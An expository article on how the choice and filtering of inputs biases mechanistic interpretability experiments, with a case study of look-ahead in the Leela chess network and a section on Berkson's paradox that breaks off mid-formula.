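# How the Choice of Inputs Biases Interpretability Experiments

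## What an interpretability experiment measures, and on which inputs

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research whose goal is to explain how a trained neural network turns an input into an output. Anyone with access to the network can read every number inside it, but the numbers are hard to interpret because there are millions or billions of them and they come from training rather than from a programmer. Researchers therefore run experiments in which they feed the network inputs, record the internal values it computes on the way to the output (its activations), change some of those values, and see whether the output changes. From many such trials they infer a mechanism, which is a computation inside the network that causally contributes to its output on some inputs.

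Interpretability experiments rarely use a random sample of the inputs a model receives in use. Researchers write inputs from a template, keep only those the model answers correctly, or drop those that look too easy, and then often state their conclusion about the model as a whole. The target distribution is the set of inputs that such a conclusion should cover, together with how often each occurs. The selection rule determines which inputs enter the experiment, and those inputs form the selected set. If the selected set differs from the target distribution in a way that is related to the mechanism, the experiment can make the mechanism look more common or more important than it is, or can hide it.

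### The workflow and its tools

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the routine that many studies follow. Researchers pick a behaviour, build a set of prompts that elicits it, and choose a metric for how strongly the model shows it. They decide whether to divide the network into layers, attention heads (the parts of a language model that carry information from one position in the text to another) or single neurons. Then they intervene on these parts, discard those that don't matter to the behaviour, and interpret the rest.

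One of their examples is a study of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. Given the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", the model continues with "18" or a higher two-digit number. The measure is the probability the model gives to those numbers minus the probability it gives to "17" and lower numbers. The researchers traced the comparison of years to late layers and the reading of the first year to earlier components, including attention heads.

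The main tool in such work is activation patching, which replaces one internal activation with its value from a run on another input and measures how the output changes. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda's *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. The experimenter then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites one layer's activations with the saved ones, and checks how the scores for "Paris" and "Rome" change. If the score for "Paris" rises, that layer carries information about which landmark the prompt names. The Louvre prompt is the comparison input, which many papers call the corrupted input.

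The choice of comparison input limits what a patching experiment can find. Patching between a prompt about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden, each ending "is the leader of", picks out components that respond to the change of person. It misses components that work the same way for both, such as those that prepare the model to name a country. If the second prompt were an Italian version of the first, patching would instead locate where the model represents the language. Heimersheim and Nanda add that patching doesn't support claims about behaviour on prompts the researcher didn't use.

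Ablation is a blunter method that removes a component's contribution, either by setting it to zero or by replacing it with its mean over the dataset, to show what depends on it. In the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", GPT-2 Small predicts "Mary" with the help of attention heads that copy the name. Ablating one of these heads causes a backup head to take over part of its job, which makes the ablated head look less important than it was. In one measurement that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. Mean ablation depends on the choice of inputs twice, because the selected inputs also determine the replacement value.

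A probe reads information from the activations without intervening on the model. It is a small classifier that researchers train to detect, for instance, whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. If it does well on new sentences, the activations carry that information, though the model may not use it.

Most studies aim at something larger than a single component. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism behind a behaviour. The usual methods, as Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe them, score every connection on every example and average the scores over the dataset. They then keep the smallest set of top-ranked connections that reproduces enough of the model's behaviour, generally 80% or more, on held-out examples. That proportion is the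 circuit's faithfulness. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

f = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing)]

where m is the model's lead, in raw output score, for the right answer over the answer that would be right for the comparison input. To get m(circuit), researchers ablate everything outside the circuit; to get m(nothing), they ablate everything. If the full model's lead is 4, the circuit's is 3 and the fully ablated model's is −1, faithfulness is 4/5, or 0.8.

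A circuit's faithfulness depends on the inputs used to measure it. In Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Rai and colleagues found a circuit for addition that scored 0.92 on held-out sums. The same circuit scored −0.17, slightly worse than the fully ablated model, when the task was to recall which object is in which box. The type of ablation also matters. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which changing the type of ablation reversed the ranking of discovery methods.

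### Why researchers select inputs

Most inputs have nothing to do with the behaviour under study. Few passages of ordinary text contain a range of years, so averaging over random text would show the year-comparing components having an effect close to zero, however much the model relies on them when a range appears. Studying a narrow behaviour also gives a result that people can interpret, whereas a vague one involves a mix of circuits. Conmy and colleagues wrote in 2023 that researchers had explained some small models on all the inputs in their training distribution, but that doing the same for language models was intractable.

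The method also limits which inputs can be used. Patching copies an activation from one place in a prompt to the matching place in another, so the two prompts should line up token by token (a token is a word or fragment that the model processes as one unit). For the sentences about Mary and John, Mueller and colleagues made sure that each name was a single token in every model they tested. Seth and colleagues think the difficulty of constructing well-formed pairs is the main practical reason circuit discovery has been largely confined to a handful of standard tasks.

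A model that cannot do a task has no successful computation to find, and Rai and colleagues consider circuit study "only meaningful for behaviors the model reliably exhibits". In the MIB results, GPT-2 Small gets 92% of the Mary-and-John sentences right and essentially none of the addition problems. The faithfulness formula also fails on a task the model cannot do if the full model favors the correct answer by no more than the ablated one, because the denominator is then close to zero.

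Some researchers also select for difficulty, to exclude inputs that the model could answer from a simple cue. For example, researchers studying look-ahead in the chess network Leela kept positions that a weaker network got wrong.

One study can select its inputs by several rules. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for the circuits that four models use to distinguish living from non-living things. For one check, the researchers kept only the 3,076 prompt pairs that had passed their filter for all four models. They used 500 "high-margin" examples from these to find the circuits, and every circuit scored above 0.85 for faithfulness on the rest. These remaining examples were new, but they had passed the same filter, so the scores don't show how faithful the circuits are on the prompts that the filter removed.

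### Existence, average effect and prevalence

How much the choice of inputs matters depends on what a study claims. Let t denote the effect of an intervention on a given input, such as the drop in the probability of the right answer when researchers ablate a component. An existence claim is that t is substantial on at least some inputs in the target distribution. An average-effect claim gives the mean of t over that distribution, E[t]. A prevalence claim gives the share of inputs on which the intervention changes the output by more than a stated amount.

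One well-controlled case is enough for an existence claim, provided the input could occur in the target distribution. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) calls its case studies of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku "existence proofs". It reports that the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts tried, and describes the published cases as a biased sample.

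Psychologists had the same argument decades ago, when critics complained that laboratory tasks were unlike everyday life. *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation* (Chow, 1987) reports the psychologist Mook's reply that experiments are about "what can happen" and not "what does happen". Some epidemiologists go further. According to *Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms*, Rothman and colleagues argued that researchers should avoid representative samples, because separate studies of, say, different age groups can reveal an effect that pooling would hide. This is a good reason to select inputs when looking for a mechanism, but it doesn't support claims about how often the mechanism matters.

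A prevalence or an average effect depends on the mix of inputs. *The ECOUTER methodology for stakeholder engagement in translational research* gives the example of planners who need to know the prevalence of type-2 diabetes in order to fund a service. If their sample contains subgroups in different proportions from the population, their estimate may be badly wrong. An estimate of an average effect can be wrong for the same reason. To estimate either quantity, a researcher needs a representative sample or enough knowledge of how the sample was selected to correct for the selection.

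An effect can also be common even when its average is zero. Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*, simulated an experiment on 50 people drawn from a population whose true effects averaged zero but varied widely. Testing each person separately showed an effect in 32 of them, and the estimated prevalence was 62%. Similarly, a component that helps on half of all inputs and hurts on the other half would seem unimportant on average even though it affects nearly all of them.

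The measured prevalence of a mechanism also depends on the tools used to detect it. Lindsey and colleagues found signs that Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned a rhyming word in advance in about half of the poems they examined. They could not tell whether the model had not planned ahead in the other poems or their tools had missed the planning.

### How selection shifts an average

Let S = 1 when the selection rule keeps an input and S = 0 when it drops it. An experiment on the selected set estimates E[t | S=1], the mean effect among the inputs kept. An average-effect claim needs E[t]. Since S is zero for every dropped input,

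E[t | S=1] = E[tS] / P(S=1).

From the definition of covariance, E[tS] = E[t] × P(S=1) + Cov(t, S). Putting this into the first line gives

E[t | S=1] = E[t] + Cov(t, S) / P(S=1).

The last term is the selection bias. Its numerator is large when inputs with large effects are more likely to pass, and its denominator is small when few inputs pass. The bias also equals the share of inputs dropped multiplied by the difference in mean effect between kept and dropped inputs. So a filter that removes 90% of inputs introduces no selection bias if the removed inputs have the same mean effect as the kept ones.

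Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives this identity for surveys, where S records whether a person's answer reached the dataset. The identity is purely algebraic, so it holds however the sample was selected. Meng also rewrites the bias as the product of the correlation between t and S, the standard deviation of t, and √((1 − p)/p), where p is the share of inputs kept. At a fixed correlation, the bias is therefore larger when the filter keeps fewer inputs, because the last factor is 1 when it keeps half of them, 3 when it keeps a tenth and about 10 when it keeps a hundredth.

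Selecting inputs can bias a component's average effect only if that effect varies across inputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured this variation using exact interventions on GPT-2 Small. Even within one narrow task, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across inputs was often close to half the mean effect, so filtering the inputs could shift the average considerably.

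In a hypothetical example, 1,000 inputs represent the target distribution. Ablating a mechanism lowers the probability of the right answer by 0.5 on 100 of them and has no effect on the other 900, so the true average effect is 0.05 and the true prevalence is 10%. A filter keeps 60 of the 100 and 90 of the 900. The mean of tS is then 60 × 0.5 / 1,000 = 0.03, and P(S=1) is 0.15, so the covariance is 0.03 − 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0225. Dividing the covariance by P(S=1) gives a bias of 0.15. The average effect measured on the filtered inputs is therefore 0.20, four times the true value.

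| Filter | Kept of the 100 | Kept of the 900 | P(S=1) | Average effect | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 1.000 | 0.050 | 10% |
| Favours the mechanism | 60 | 90 | 0.150 | 0.200 | 40% |
| Favours it, and is harsher | 60 | 9 | 0.069 | 0.435 | 87% |
| Harsh but unrelated to it | 10 | 90 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 10% |
| Works against it | 5 | 450 | 0.455 | 0.005 | 1% |

Between the second row and the third the covariance hardly moves, from 0.0225 to about 0.027, but the share kept falls by more than half and the bias more than doubles. The prevalence column follows the same identity, with t replaced by a variable that is 1 when the effect exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. For someone who only wants to show that the mechanism exists, the third filter is the best of the lot, since nearly nine in ten of the inputs it keeps exercise the mechanism. (When a rule selects on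 an outcome that two mechanisms both influence, which statisticians call a collider, it can also change how the two appear to be related.)

Collecting more inputs through the same filter does not remove the bias. For the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of only about −0.005 between being a Trump voter and having one's answer recorded in the survey data. With that correlation, 2.3 million self-selected answers are about as accurate as a simple random sample of 400. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of vaccine uptake in India with official records. The survey with a median of 25,000 respondents was off by 37% on average, while the designed survey of about 2,700 was off by 14%.

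The usual stability checks don't reveal the problem either. Méloux and colleagues redrew their datasets at random, with replacement, and searched for the circuit again each time. On average, two circuits found this way shared only 56% of the connections that appeared in either. They sensibly recommend that researchers routinely report such figures to show sampling noise. But each redrawn dataset contains only inputs that had already passed the selection rule, so a circuit can be perfectly stable under resampling and still give a wrong picture of the target distribution.

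## How positions were selected in the study of look-ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a chess engine that combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible continuations. The network can also play without the search, by taking in a board and assigning a probability to every legal move in a single pass. A bot using only this kind of network reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, which is below the best human players but far above most amateurs. People and conventional chess programs need to work through future moves to play this well. Leela's network might do something similar within its single pass, or it might have learned a very large number of rules of thumb about the current board.

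In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether the network uses look-ahead, which they define as representing particular moves it is likely to play later and using them to choose its current move. They published the thresholds for all the filters they used to select positions, so readers can ask how each filter affected the results.

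Leela treats each of the 64 squares as a language model treats a token, so every square has its own activations in each of the network's 15 layers. In the paper's main example, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate with a rook on h4. The paper counts each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third move and h4 is its target square. If Leela looks ahead, the network should contain information about the rook move while it is still choosing the knight move. The researchers guessed that this information would be in the activations for d4, where the rook starts, or h4, where it lands.

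### From 900,000 puzzles to 22,500

Strong players judge many positions without calculating, so the researchers looked for tactical positions instead of a typical sample. They expected look-ahead to matter most in these positions, where the best move depends on a forced sequence. They started from 900,000 puzzles in Lichess's public collection. Software extracts these puzzles from human games by looking for interesting positions, so the starting set was already far from ordinary play. Each puzzle has one winning move and comes with its principal variation, the best sequence of moves for both sides.

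The first results on tactics puzzles were promising but noisy, and the effects were often small. Jenner recalls this in a LessWrong post about the project, also titled *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), and suspects that pattern matching was enough to solve many of the puzzles. The team then tried the puzzles on Little Demon 2, a network with 390,000 parameters compared with Leela's 109 million. Discarding the puzzles that it could solve made the results "instantly cleaner".

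| Part of the rule | A puzzle stays in if | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker-model filter | the small network gives each of the player's moves at most 10% | to remove puzzles that simple cues can solve |
| Success filter | Leela gives each of the player's moves at least 50% | to know which line of play to look for |
| Structural constraint | the small network gives the opponent's reply at least 50% | to have only one follow-up move to look for |

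About 22,500 puzzles passed, or 2.5% of the starting set. Most of the others failed because the small network could solve them. To pass the weaker-model filter, a puzzle had to be hard for the small network at every move the player has to make, not only the first. The team chose this filter over Lichess's difficulty ratings, which come from people attempting the puzzles, because they wanted a direct measure of what is hard for a neural network.

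The success filter removes puzzles that Leela gets wrong, because the researchers couldn't know whether the network might be representing the correct line or one of the many incorrect ones. It also removes puzzles that Leela solves in its middle layers and then gets wrong, which *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) later studied. Jenner explained the reason for the structural constraint in an interview with Filan (2024), *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*. If the opponent has two good replies, the player's next move depends on which one is played, so there is no single future move to look for.

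The researchers set the thresholds after inspecting a few puzzles by hand and did not tune them on any interpretability result, which avoids the bias of adjusting a cutoff until the effect looks large. The decision to use a weaker-model filter lacks this protection, because the team made it after seeing noisy results without the filter. Filtering was a reasonable way to find look-ahead if it exists, but it makes the average effects in the paper a poor guide to the average over all 900,000 puzzles.

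The formula for selection bias gives a rough idea of how much filtering can shift the measured average. When a filter keeps a fraction p = 2.5% of inputs, the factor √((1 − p)/p) is about 6.2, so a correlation of only 0.1 between passing the filter and the size of an effect would raise the measured average by about 0.6 standard deviations. The actual correlation is unknown, though the small effects before filtering suggest that it was positive.

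### How the comparison boards were chosen

Activation patching also needs a comparison input for each puzzle, which in this study was a slightly different board. When the researchers used another puzzle from the dataset instead, many parts of the network seemed important and the experiment didn't single out any of them. Small changes to the board that altered the best move for a non-obvious reason worked much better. The researchers first made these changes by hand and then automated the search for them, again using the small network.

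For each puzzle, their program generated a few hundred variants of the board. Each variant had one change: an extra pawn, a missing pawn, or a piece other than a pawn on a different square. The program discarded illegal positions and then applied three tests:

- Leela's probability for the original best move had to fall below 10%.
- The small network's log odds for that move could fall by no more than 0.2. The log odds of a move with probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), so a move at 10% could drop to about 8.3%.
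- The position could not become much better for the player according to Leela's own evaluation, since that usually meant that some other move had become extremely good, such as capturing a queen.

Among the variants that passed, the program took the one that changed the small network's move probabilities the least.

The experiment therefore uses the small network twice, to select positions in which simple cues fail and to select changes to the board that simple cues don't reflect. Patching doesn't detect anything that works the same way on both boards, so it won't detect these cues, however much they contribute to Leela's move. According to Jenner's post, studying a model on inputs chosen this way amounts to studying how it outperforms the smaller model. That is a well-defined topic, but narrower than how Leela chooses its moves.

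### Results on the selected puzzles

The researchers patched one square in one layer at a time and measured how far the log odds of the correct move fell. The square that differed between the two boards mattered most in the early layers, and the target square of the first move mattered most in the late layers. Both results were expected from the way the network is built. But in the middle layers, the target square of the third move stood out. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 13%.

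For comparison, the team took the largest effect among the 61 remaining squares in each puzzle and averaged these values. The result was 0.55, which would lower a move's probability from 50% to about 37%. This baseline is demanding because it uses whichever of the other squares matters most in each puzzle.

The next experiment tested which attention heads carry the information. One head in layer 12, L12H12, had a much larger average effect than any other. It often moves information from the target square of the third move to the target square of the first. The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for every pair of squares, and the weight linking these two squares was the largest in 29.8% of puzzles. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. This had a much larger effect than setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero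 together.

The researchers also identified other heads, among the network's 360, that attend along the moves of particular pieces, with 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. They suspected that Leela uses these heads partly to compute what a piece will do after reaching its future square. To test this, they blocked the information leaving the third move's target square, but only in the heads for the type of piece making that move. In the rook example, this should keep the network from detecting that the rook on h4 gives checkmate. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces, or the information from a random square, had little effect. The team ran this test only on puzzles with more than three moves, so that there was something left to analyse after the third.

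These percentages are prevalence figures with a threshold of 1.5, but they cover only the selected puzzles, and the last percentage covers only the longer puzzles among them. Jenner told Filan that even among the selected puzzles, some showed practically no effect, though the effects were large where they appeared. The team looked at some of the puzzles without an effect by hand and could usually explain why it was missing, but Jenner conceded that this "maybe [...] shouldn't convince readers".

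Finally, the researchers trained a probe to identify the third move's target square from the network's activations and the first move's target square. It was right 92% of the time after layer 12. The same kind of probe, trained on a copy of Leela with random weights, was right only 15% of the time, so the probe's accuracy depended at least partly on what Leela had learned.

The probe's 92% accuracy depends on the selection more directly than the patching results do. The researchers trained the probe on 70% of the selected puzzles and tested it on the other 30%. In all of these puzzles, the opponent's reply is fairly obvious and Leela goes on to find the third move. In an ordinary position, the opponent may have several reasonable replies, so even a network that looked ahead perfectly could not know the third move in advance. Lower accuracy on ordinary positions would therefore not show that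 Leela looks ahead less in them.

### The filter favoured sacrifices

The researchers noticed that their selection had changed the mix of puzzles. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the first and second moves have the same target square, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. In these positions the player often sacrifices a piece and the opponent captures it, as in the example with the knight on g6. They suggest that the small network finds sacrifices harder to spot, so puzzles with sacrifices pass the filter more often.

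Puzzles with a shared target square were more than five times as likely to enter the experiment as those without one. Of the original 900,000 puzzles, about 423,000 have a shared target square, and about 18,700 of those (4.4%) passed. Of the other 477,000, about 3,800 (0.8%) passed.

The effects were generally much stronger in puzzles with a shared square, so the mix of puzzles affects the average. Suppose, for illustration, that a head had an average effect of 0.4 in these puzzles and 0.1 in the others. Its average would be about 0.35 with the selected mix and about 0.24 with the original mix, so changing the proportions alone would have raised it by nearly half. The true difference could be larger, since the weaker-model filter may also have favoured puzzles with strong effects within each group.

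Most results showed the same pattern in both groups, but those for L12H12 did not. In positions where the target squares differed, removing the single weight had less effect than removing the other 4,095 together, the reverse of the result on the full selected set. Jenner and colleagues think the head may have a different function in those positions. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, also found that the head matters most when the first two moves share a square. Jenner and colleagues were right to report the two groups separately, because a reader who saw only the combined result could mistake a mechanism that works mainly in sacrifices for a general one.

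### What the researchers claim

The main claim is that Leela "has learned to use look-ahead in certain states". The abstract of the 2024 preprint calls the findings an "existence proof", which the published version changes to "clear evidence". The conclusion makes a slightly broader claim, that look-ahead plays an important role in many tactically complex positions. The large average effects across 22,500 such positions support this claim too, as long as "tactically complex" means positions like the ones that passed the filter.

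The researchers say that they do not think Leela looks ahead in every position, and that they cannot describe the algorithm it uses. They tested for look-ahead along a single line, not for search, in which the network would compare several lines. (*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) has since reported parallel reasoning in Leela.) They add that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly, and that the role of look-ahead across all inputs depends on how Leela combines it with simple heuristics, which they did not study.

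In the comments under the LessWrong post, Jenner pointed out that the experiments used only 2.5% of an already filtered set of puzzles, and that, anecdotally, the mechanisms were "much less prevalent in random states". Much of Leela's strength comes from very good decisions in normal positions, which add up over a game.

When Filan asked about positions where the experiments showed no sign of look-ahead, Jenner guessed that some look-ahead is always going on, because it is probably hard for a neural network to switch a circuit off completely. In many positions, heuristics would already give the right move, so removing the look-ahead would make no difference. If this is right, look-ahead could be present in almost every position but rarely change the output.

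### A reply based on composed problems

LessWrong user p.b. thought the network might instead have learned patterns that span several moves, which would also fit the evidence. For example, it could have learned that a knight move to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, its escape square is covered and a rook can reach the h-file. This pattern works only if the rook can safely land on h4, so interfering with h4 would damage the network's choice under this explanation too. To p.b., real look-ahead is a general procedure that would also work on combinations unlike any in the training data. Jenner replied that memorised patterns and general algorithms are two ends of a continuum, and that Leela is probably somewhere in the middle.

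p.b. then ran a separate test, which *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) describes. The test relies on the fact that Leela's network also estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. If it chooses the first move of a forced mate because it has worked out the mate, it should also give a high probability of winning. If it has only recognised a promising move, that probability could stay low.

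The positions came from the problem collection of Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition. Composers usually design such problems to be hard to guess, and the positions look unlike those in ordinary games. p.b. expected that a network without a general procedure would do badly on them. Of 193,704 problems, 54,424 used normal rules and had a solution that the chess engine Stockfish confirmed. In many of these, White has an easy win and the difficulty is finding the fastest mate, which Leela was never trained to do. p.b. therefore kept only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move, about 1% of the collection. In 1,274 of these, White could force mate in fewer than ten moves.

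Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the 1,895 mate problems. It solved longer mates more often than shorter ones, although longer mates are normally harder for a player who calculates. Its estimated probability of winning averaged about 40% for the mates it solved, whatever their length, and about 30% for those it missed. When White was far enough behind in material, the average fell to zero even for problems Leela had solved. p.b. accepted that Leela might mix pattern recognition with occasional look-ahead, but thought the results ruled out deliberate calculation as the source of a substantial part of its skill at solving puzzles or predicting game outcomes.

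In a comment under p.b.'s post, Jenner suggested that many of the problems were simply too hard for Leela. It would then often get the first move right by luck, because the move looked natural, without having found the reason it works. Jenner and colleagues had tried to exclude such cases by discarding puzzles in which even the small network found the first move. Jenner also made some predictions about the composed problems:

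- The small network would give the correct first moves a non-trivial probability.
- Leela would be less confident than on the 22,500 puzzles.
- It would often miss later moves after finding the first.
- The patching effects would be smaller.

Jenner thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, but objected to "ruling out" a larger role based on another narrow set of puzzles.

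p.b. had considered filtering with a weaker network too, but expected critics to say that this would adversarially select puzzles that transformers are bad at and then show that a bigger transformer is bad at them as well. For p.b.'s purpose this is a fair worry. Two networks may share weaknesses, so removing everything the weaker one solves would probably leave a set on which the stronger one also does worse than usual. Part of its poor performance would then come from the filter.

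The same objection doesn't apply to Jenner and colleagues, because their success filter removes every puzzle that Leela fails. However, this means their selected set can't be used to measure how often Leela succeeds. Because p.b. didn't use a weaker-model filter, the solved problems include any that Leela guessed from a simple cue. These guesses would pull the average win probability of the solved problems down towards that of the unsolved ones, which makes the small gap between 40% and 30% hard to interpret.

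### What each set of positions could have shown

The 22,500 puzzles could have produced a negative result because, as Sandmann and colleagues point out about the same filters, none of them selects for look-ahead itself. A network that solved hard puzzles using only features of the current board could have passed every filter without the third move's target square standing out. The large effect on that square is therefore evidence that information about future moves matters. It is weaker evidence against p.b.'s patterns, which would also make the square important. Settling that question would take positions whose combinations never occurred in training, rather than different puzzles of the same kind.

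The composed problems come closer to this, and a high win probability on them would have been strong evidence for a general procedure. The low probabilities that p.b. found are harder to interpret. A mate in five by White takes nine moves, counting both sides' moves as the paper does. Jenner and colleagues tested for look-ahead to the third move, and Cruz found that Leela's look-ahead seems to reach its limit at around the seventh. A network with that limit would usually fail to reach the end of the longer mates, but this doesn't explain the results on the short ones, where the average win probability was no higher. The short mates are the best evidence in p.b.'s study that Leela often finds the first move without working out the mate.

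In the published version of the paper, Jenner and colleagues repeated their interventions on the 22,500 puzzles and measured the win probability instead of the probability of the correct move. The overall pattern was similar, and patching the third move's target square again had a large effect. So the network's evaluation of these puzzles does depend on information stored at the square of a future move. This is compatible with p.b.'s finding, because Leela may work out the sequence in puzzles it can solve with confidence and rely on a natural-looking first move in problems that are too hard for it.

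Neither set of positions can show how much look-ahead contributes to Leela's play in ordinary games. Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles in which look-ahead was especially likely to matter, and p.b. selected problems in which a network without a general procedure was likely to fail, so the two selections bias an estimate in opposite directions. The measurements also differed, since Jenner and colleagues measured the effect of interventions inside the network and p.b. measured the agreement between two of its outputs. Patching the network on p.b.'s problems and checking its win probabilities on Jenner and colleagues' 22,500 puzzles would show how much of the disagreement comes from the positions and how much from the measurements. An estimate for ordinary games would require both tests on positions drawn at random from those games.

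## Berkson's paradox and mechanisms that seem to be linked

The chess studies did not settle how look-ahead relates to the simpler heuristics in Leela's network. The two might work independently, or look-ahead might start only when the heuristics give no clear answer. Researchers could record when each is active across many positions and check whether their activity is correlated, but the rule used to select positions can produce a correlation even if the mechanisms are unrelated. This is Berkson's paradox, in which selecting a sample based on a shared effect of two causes creates or changes an association between them.

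### The hospital example

According to Downey's *Jumping to Conclusions*, some doctors in the 1940s removed gall bladders to treat diabetes. They thought diabetes was related to cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gall bladder. In *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*, the Mayo Clinic statistician Berkson (1946) warned that hospital records could suggest such a relation where none existed.

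Downey demonstrates the problem with a simplified version of the original figures. In an imaginary population of one million, 1% have diabetes, 3% have cholecystitis, and having one makes no difference to the chance of having the other. People with one of the conditions have a 5% chance of appearing in the hospital's records, people with both have a chance of nearly 10%, and everyone else has a chance of 1%. The records should then contain 514 people with diabetes, of whom 29 (5.7%) also have cholecystitis. They should contain 11,088 people without diabetes, of whom 1,485 (13.4%) have cholecystitis. The rate is higher among patients without diabetes because they must have come to the hospital for some other reason, and cholecystitis is one of the more likely reasons. Anyone who saw only the records might wrongly think that diabetes protects the gall bladder.

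Being in the records is a collider, a variable caused by two others. The name comes from causal diagrams, where the arrows from the two causes collide at their shared effect. *A structural approach to selection bias* (2004) argues that many selection biases in epidemiology have this structure, and that selection may also depend on causes of the two variables instead of the variables themselves. The second case is easy to overlook in interpretability. If long inputs activate one mechanism in a language model and rare words activate another, then keeping only inputs that are long or contain a rare word will make the two mechanisms seem linked, even though neither affects which inputs the researcher keeps.

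The distortion can be large in real data. The odds ratio, a common measure of association, divides the odds of having one condition among people who have the other by the odds among people who don't. A value of 1 means no association. Sackett's *Bias in Analytic Research* presents data in which the odds ratio for two kinds of disease was 1.06 in the general population and 4.06 among people who had recently been in hospital. The diseases seemed to occur together in the hospital sample, the opposite of the pattern in Downey's example.

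### Two mechanisms that each suffice

Suppose a model has two mechanisms. Mechanism A is a sophisticated computation, active on 30% of inputs in the target distribution. Mechanism B is a shortcut, active on 60%. The two are independent, so A is active on 30% of inputs whether or not B is active. The model gets the right answer exactly when at least one of them is active. Out of 1,000 inputs, the counts are as follows.

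| | B active | B inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A active | 180 (right) | 120 (right) | 300 |
| A inactive | 420 (right) | 280 (wrong) | 700 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

A success filter keeps only the 720 inputs the model gets right. A is active on 300 of them, or 42%. Where B is active, A is active on 30% of inputs (180 of 600), the same as before filtering. Where B is inactive, A is active on all 120 inputs, because the filter has removed every input on which both were inactive. The correlation between A and B is zero over the original 1,000 inputs but about −0.53 over the 720.

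The model has no component that detects B's failure and activates A, but a researcher who has only the 720 inputs might look for one. In those inputs, A appears to switch on when B fails, with no exceptions in 120 cases. Such a design would also make sense, since a network could save computation by running the more compute-intensive mechanism only when the other one fails.

Price and Wharton (2023), in *Why Entanglement?*, illustrate the same mistake with a hospital ward that admits only people infected with at least one of two rare viruses. Without the first virus, a patient who has it would most likely have had neither and would not have been on the ward. But the patient might mistakenly think, "If I hadn't caught this one, I would have caught the other," because everyone on the ward who lacks one virus has the other. Similarly, if A had been inactive on one of the 120 inputs, B would not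 have taken over. The model would have given a wrong answer, and the researcher would have dropped the input.

Researchers can easily build a research programme on a correlation that comes only from how the sample was selected. *A Synergistic Perspective on Multivariate Computation and Causality in Complex Systems* describes an imaginary psychologist who finds that talent and attractiveness are negatively correlated among Hollywood actors, and proposes to study how the genes for the two work against each other. People with neither quality rarely become famous actors, so the correlation would appear even if no genes worked this way.

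A link of this kind is plausible in neural networks, so researchers should not dismiss it. The backup heads in GPT-2 Small are a real example, but the evidence for them comes from ablation, not from a pattern of activity.

The correlation in the example is so strong partly because the model never guesses correctly. If it guessed right on 20% of the inputs where both mechanisms are inactive, another 56 inputs would pass the filter. A would then be active on 68% of the kept inputs where B is inactive, and the correlation would be −0.33. On yes-or-no questions, where half the guesses are right, the figures would be 46% and −0.16. These weaker correlations may be harder to recognise as artefacts because they look more like ordinary experimental data than a rule without exceptions does.

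An unreliable filter also weakens the link without removing it. If an automatic grader passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, A is active on 79% of the kept inputs where B is inactive and 30% of those where B is active. A random sample of the right answers has the full correlation of −0.53, apart from sampling noise.

### When the right answer requires both

If the model instead needs both mechanisms to get the answer right, only 180 of the 1,000 inputs pass the success filter, and both A and B are active on every one. Since neither varies, the correlation between them is undefined. A researcher also could not train a probe to detect A on these inputs, because the set contains no examples in which A is inactive. Each mechanism would seem to be active on every input, although A is active on only 30% of the target distribution and B on 60%.

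A researcher who instead studied the 820 wrong answers would find a correlation of −0.42 between A and B, because A is active on 30% of these inputs where B is inactive and on none where B is active. The two mechanisms are independent, but the model answers correctly whenever both are active, so those inputs are not among the errors. The researcher could easily conclude, wrongly, that one mechanism suppresses the other.

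### The size and direction of the bias

The effect of a selection rule on the association between two on-or-off variables depends on four probabilities. Let p₁₁ be the chance that the rule keeps an input on which A and B are both active, p₁₀ the chance when only A is active, p₀₁ the chance when only B is active, and p₀₀ the chance when both are inactive. Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2018), in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables*, give the result as

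odds ratio in the selected set = odds ratio in the target distribution × (p₁₁ × p₀₀) / (p₁₀ × p₀₁).

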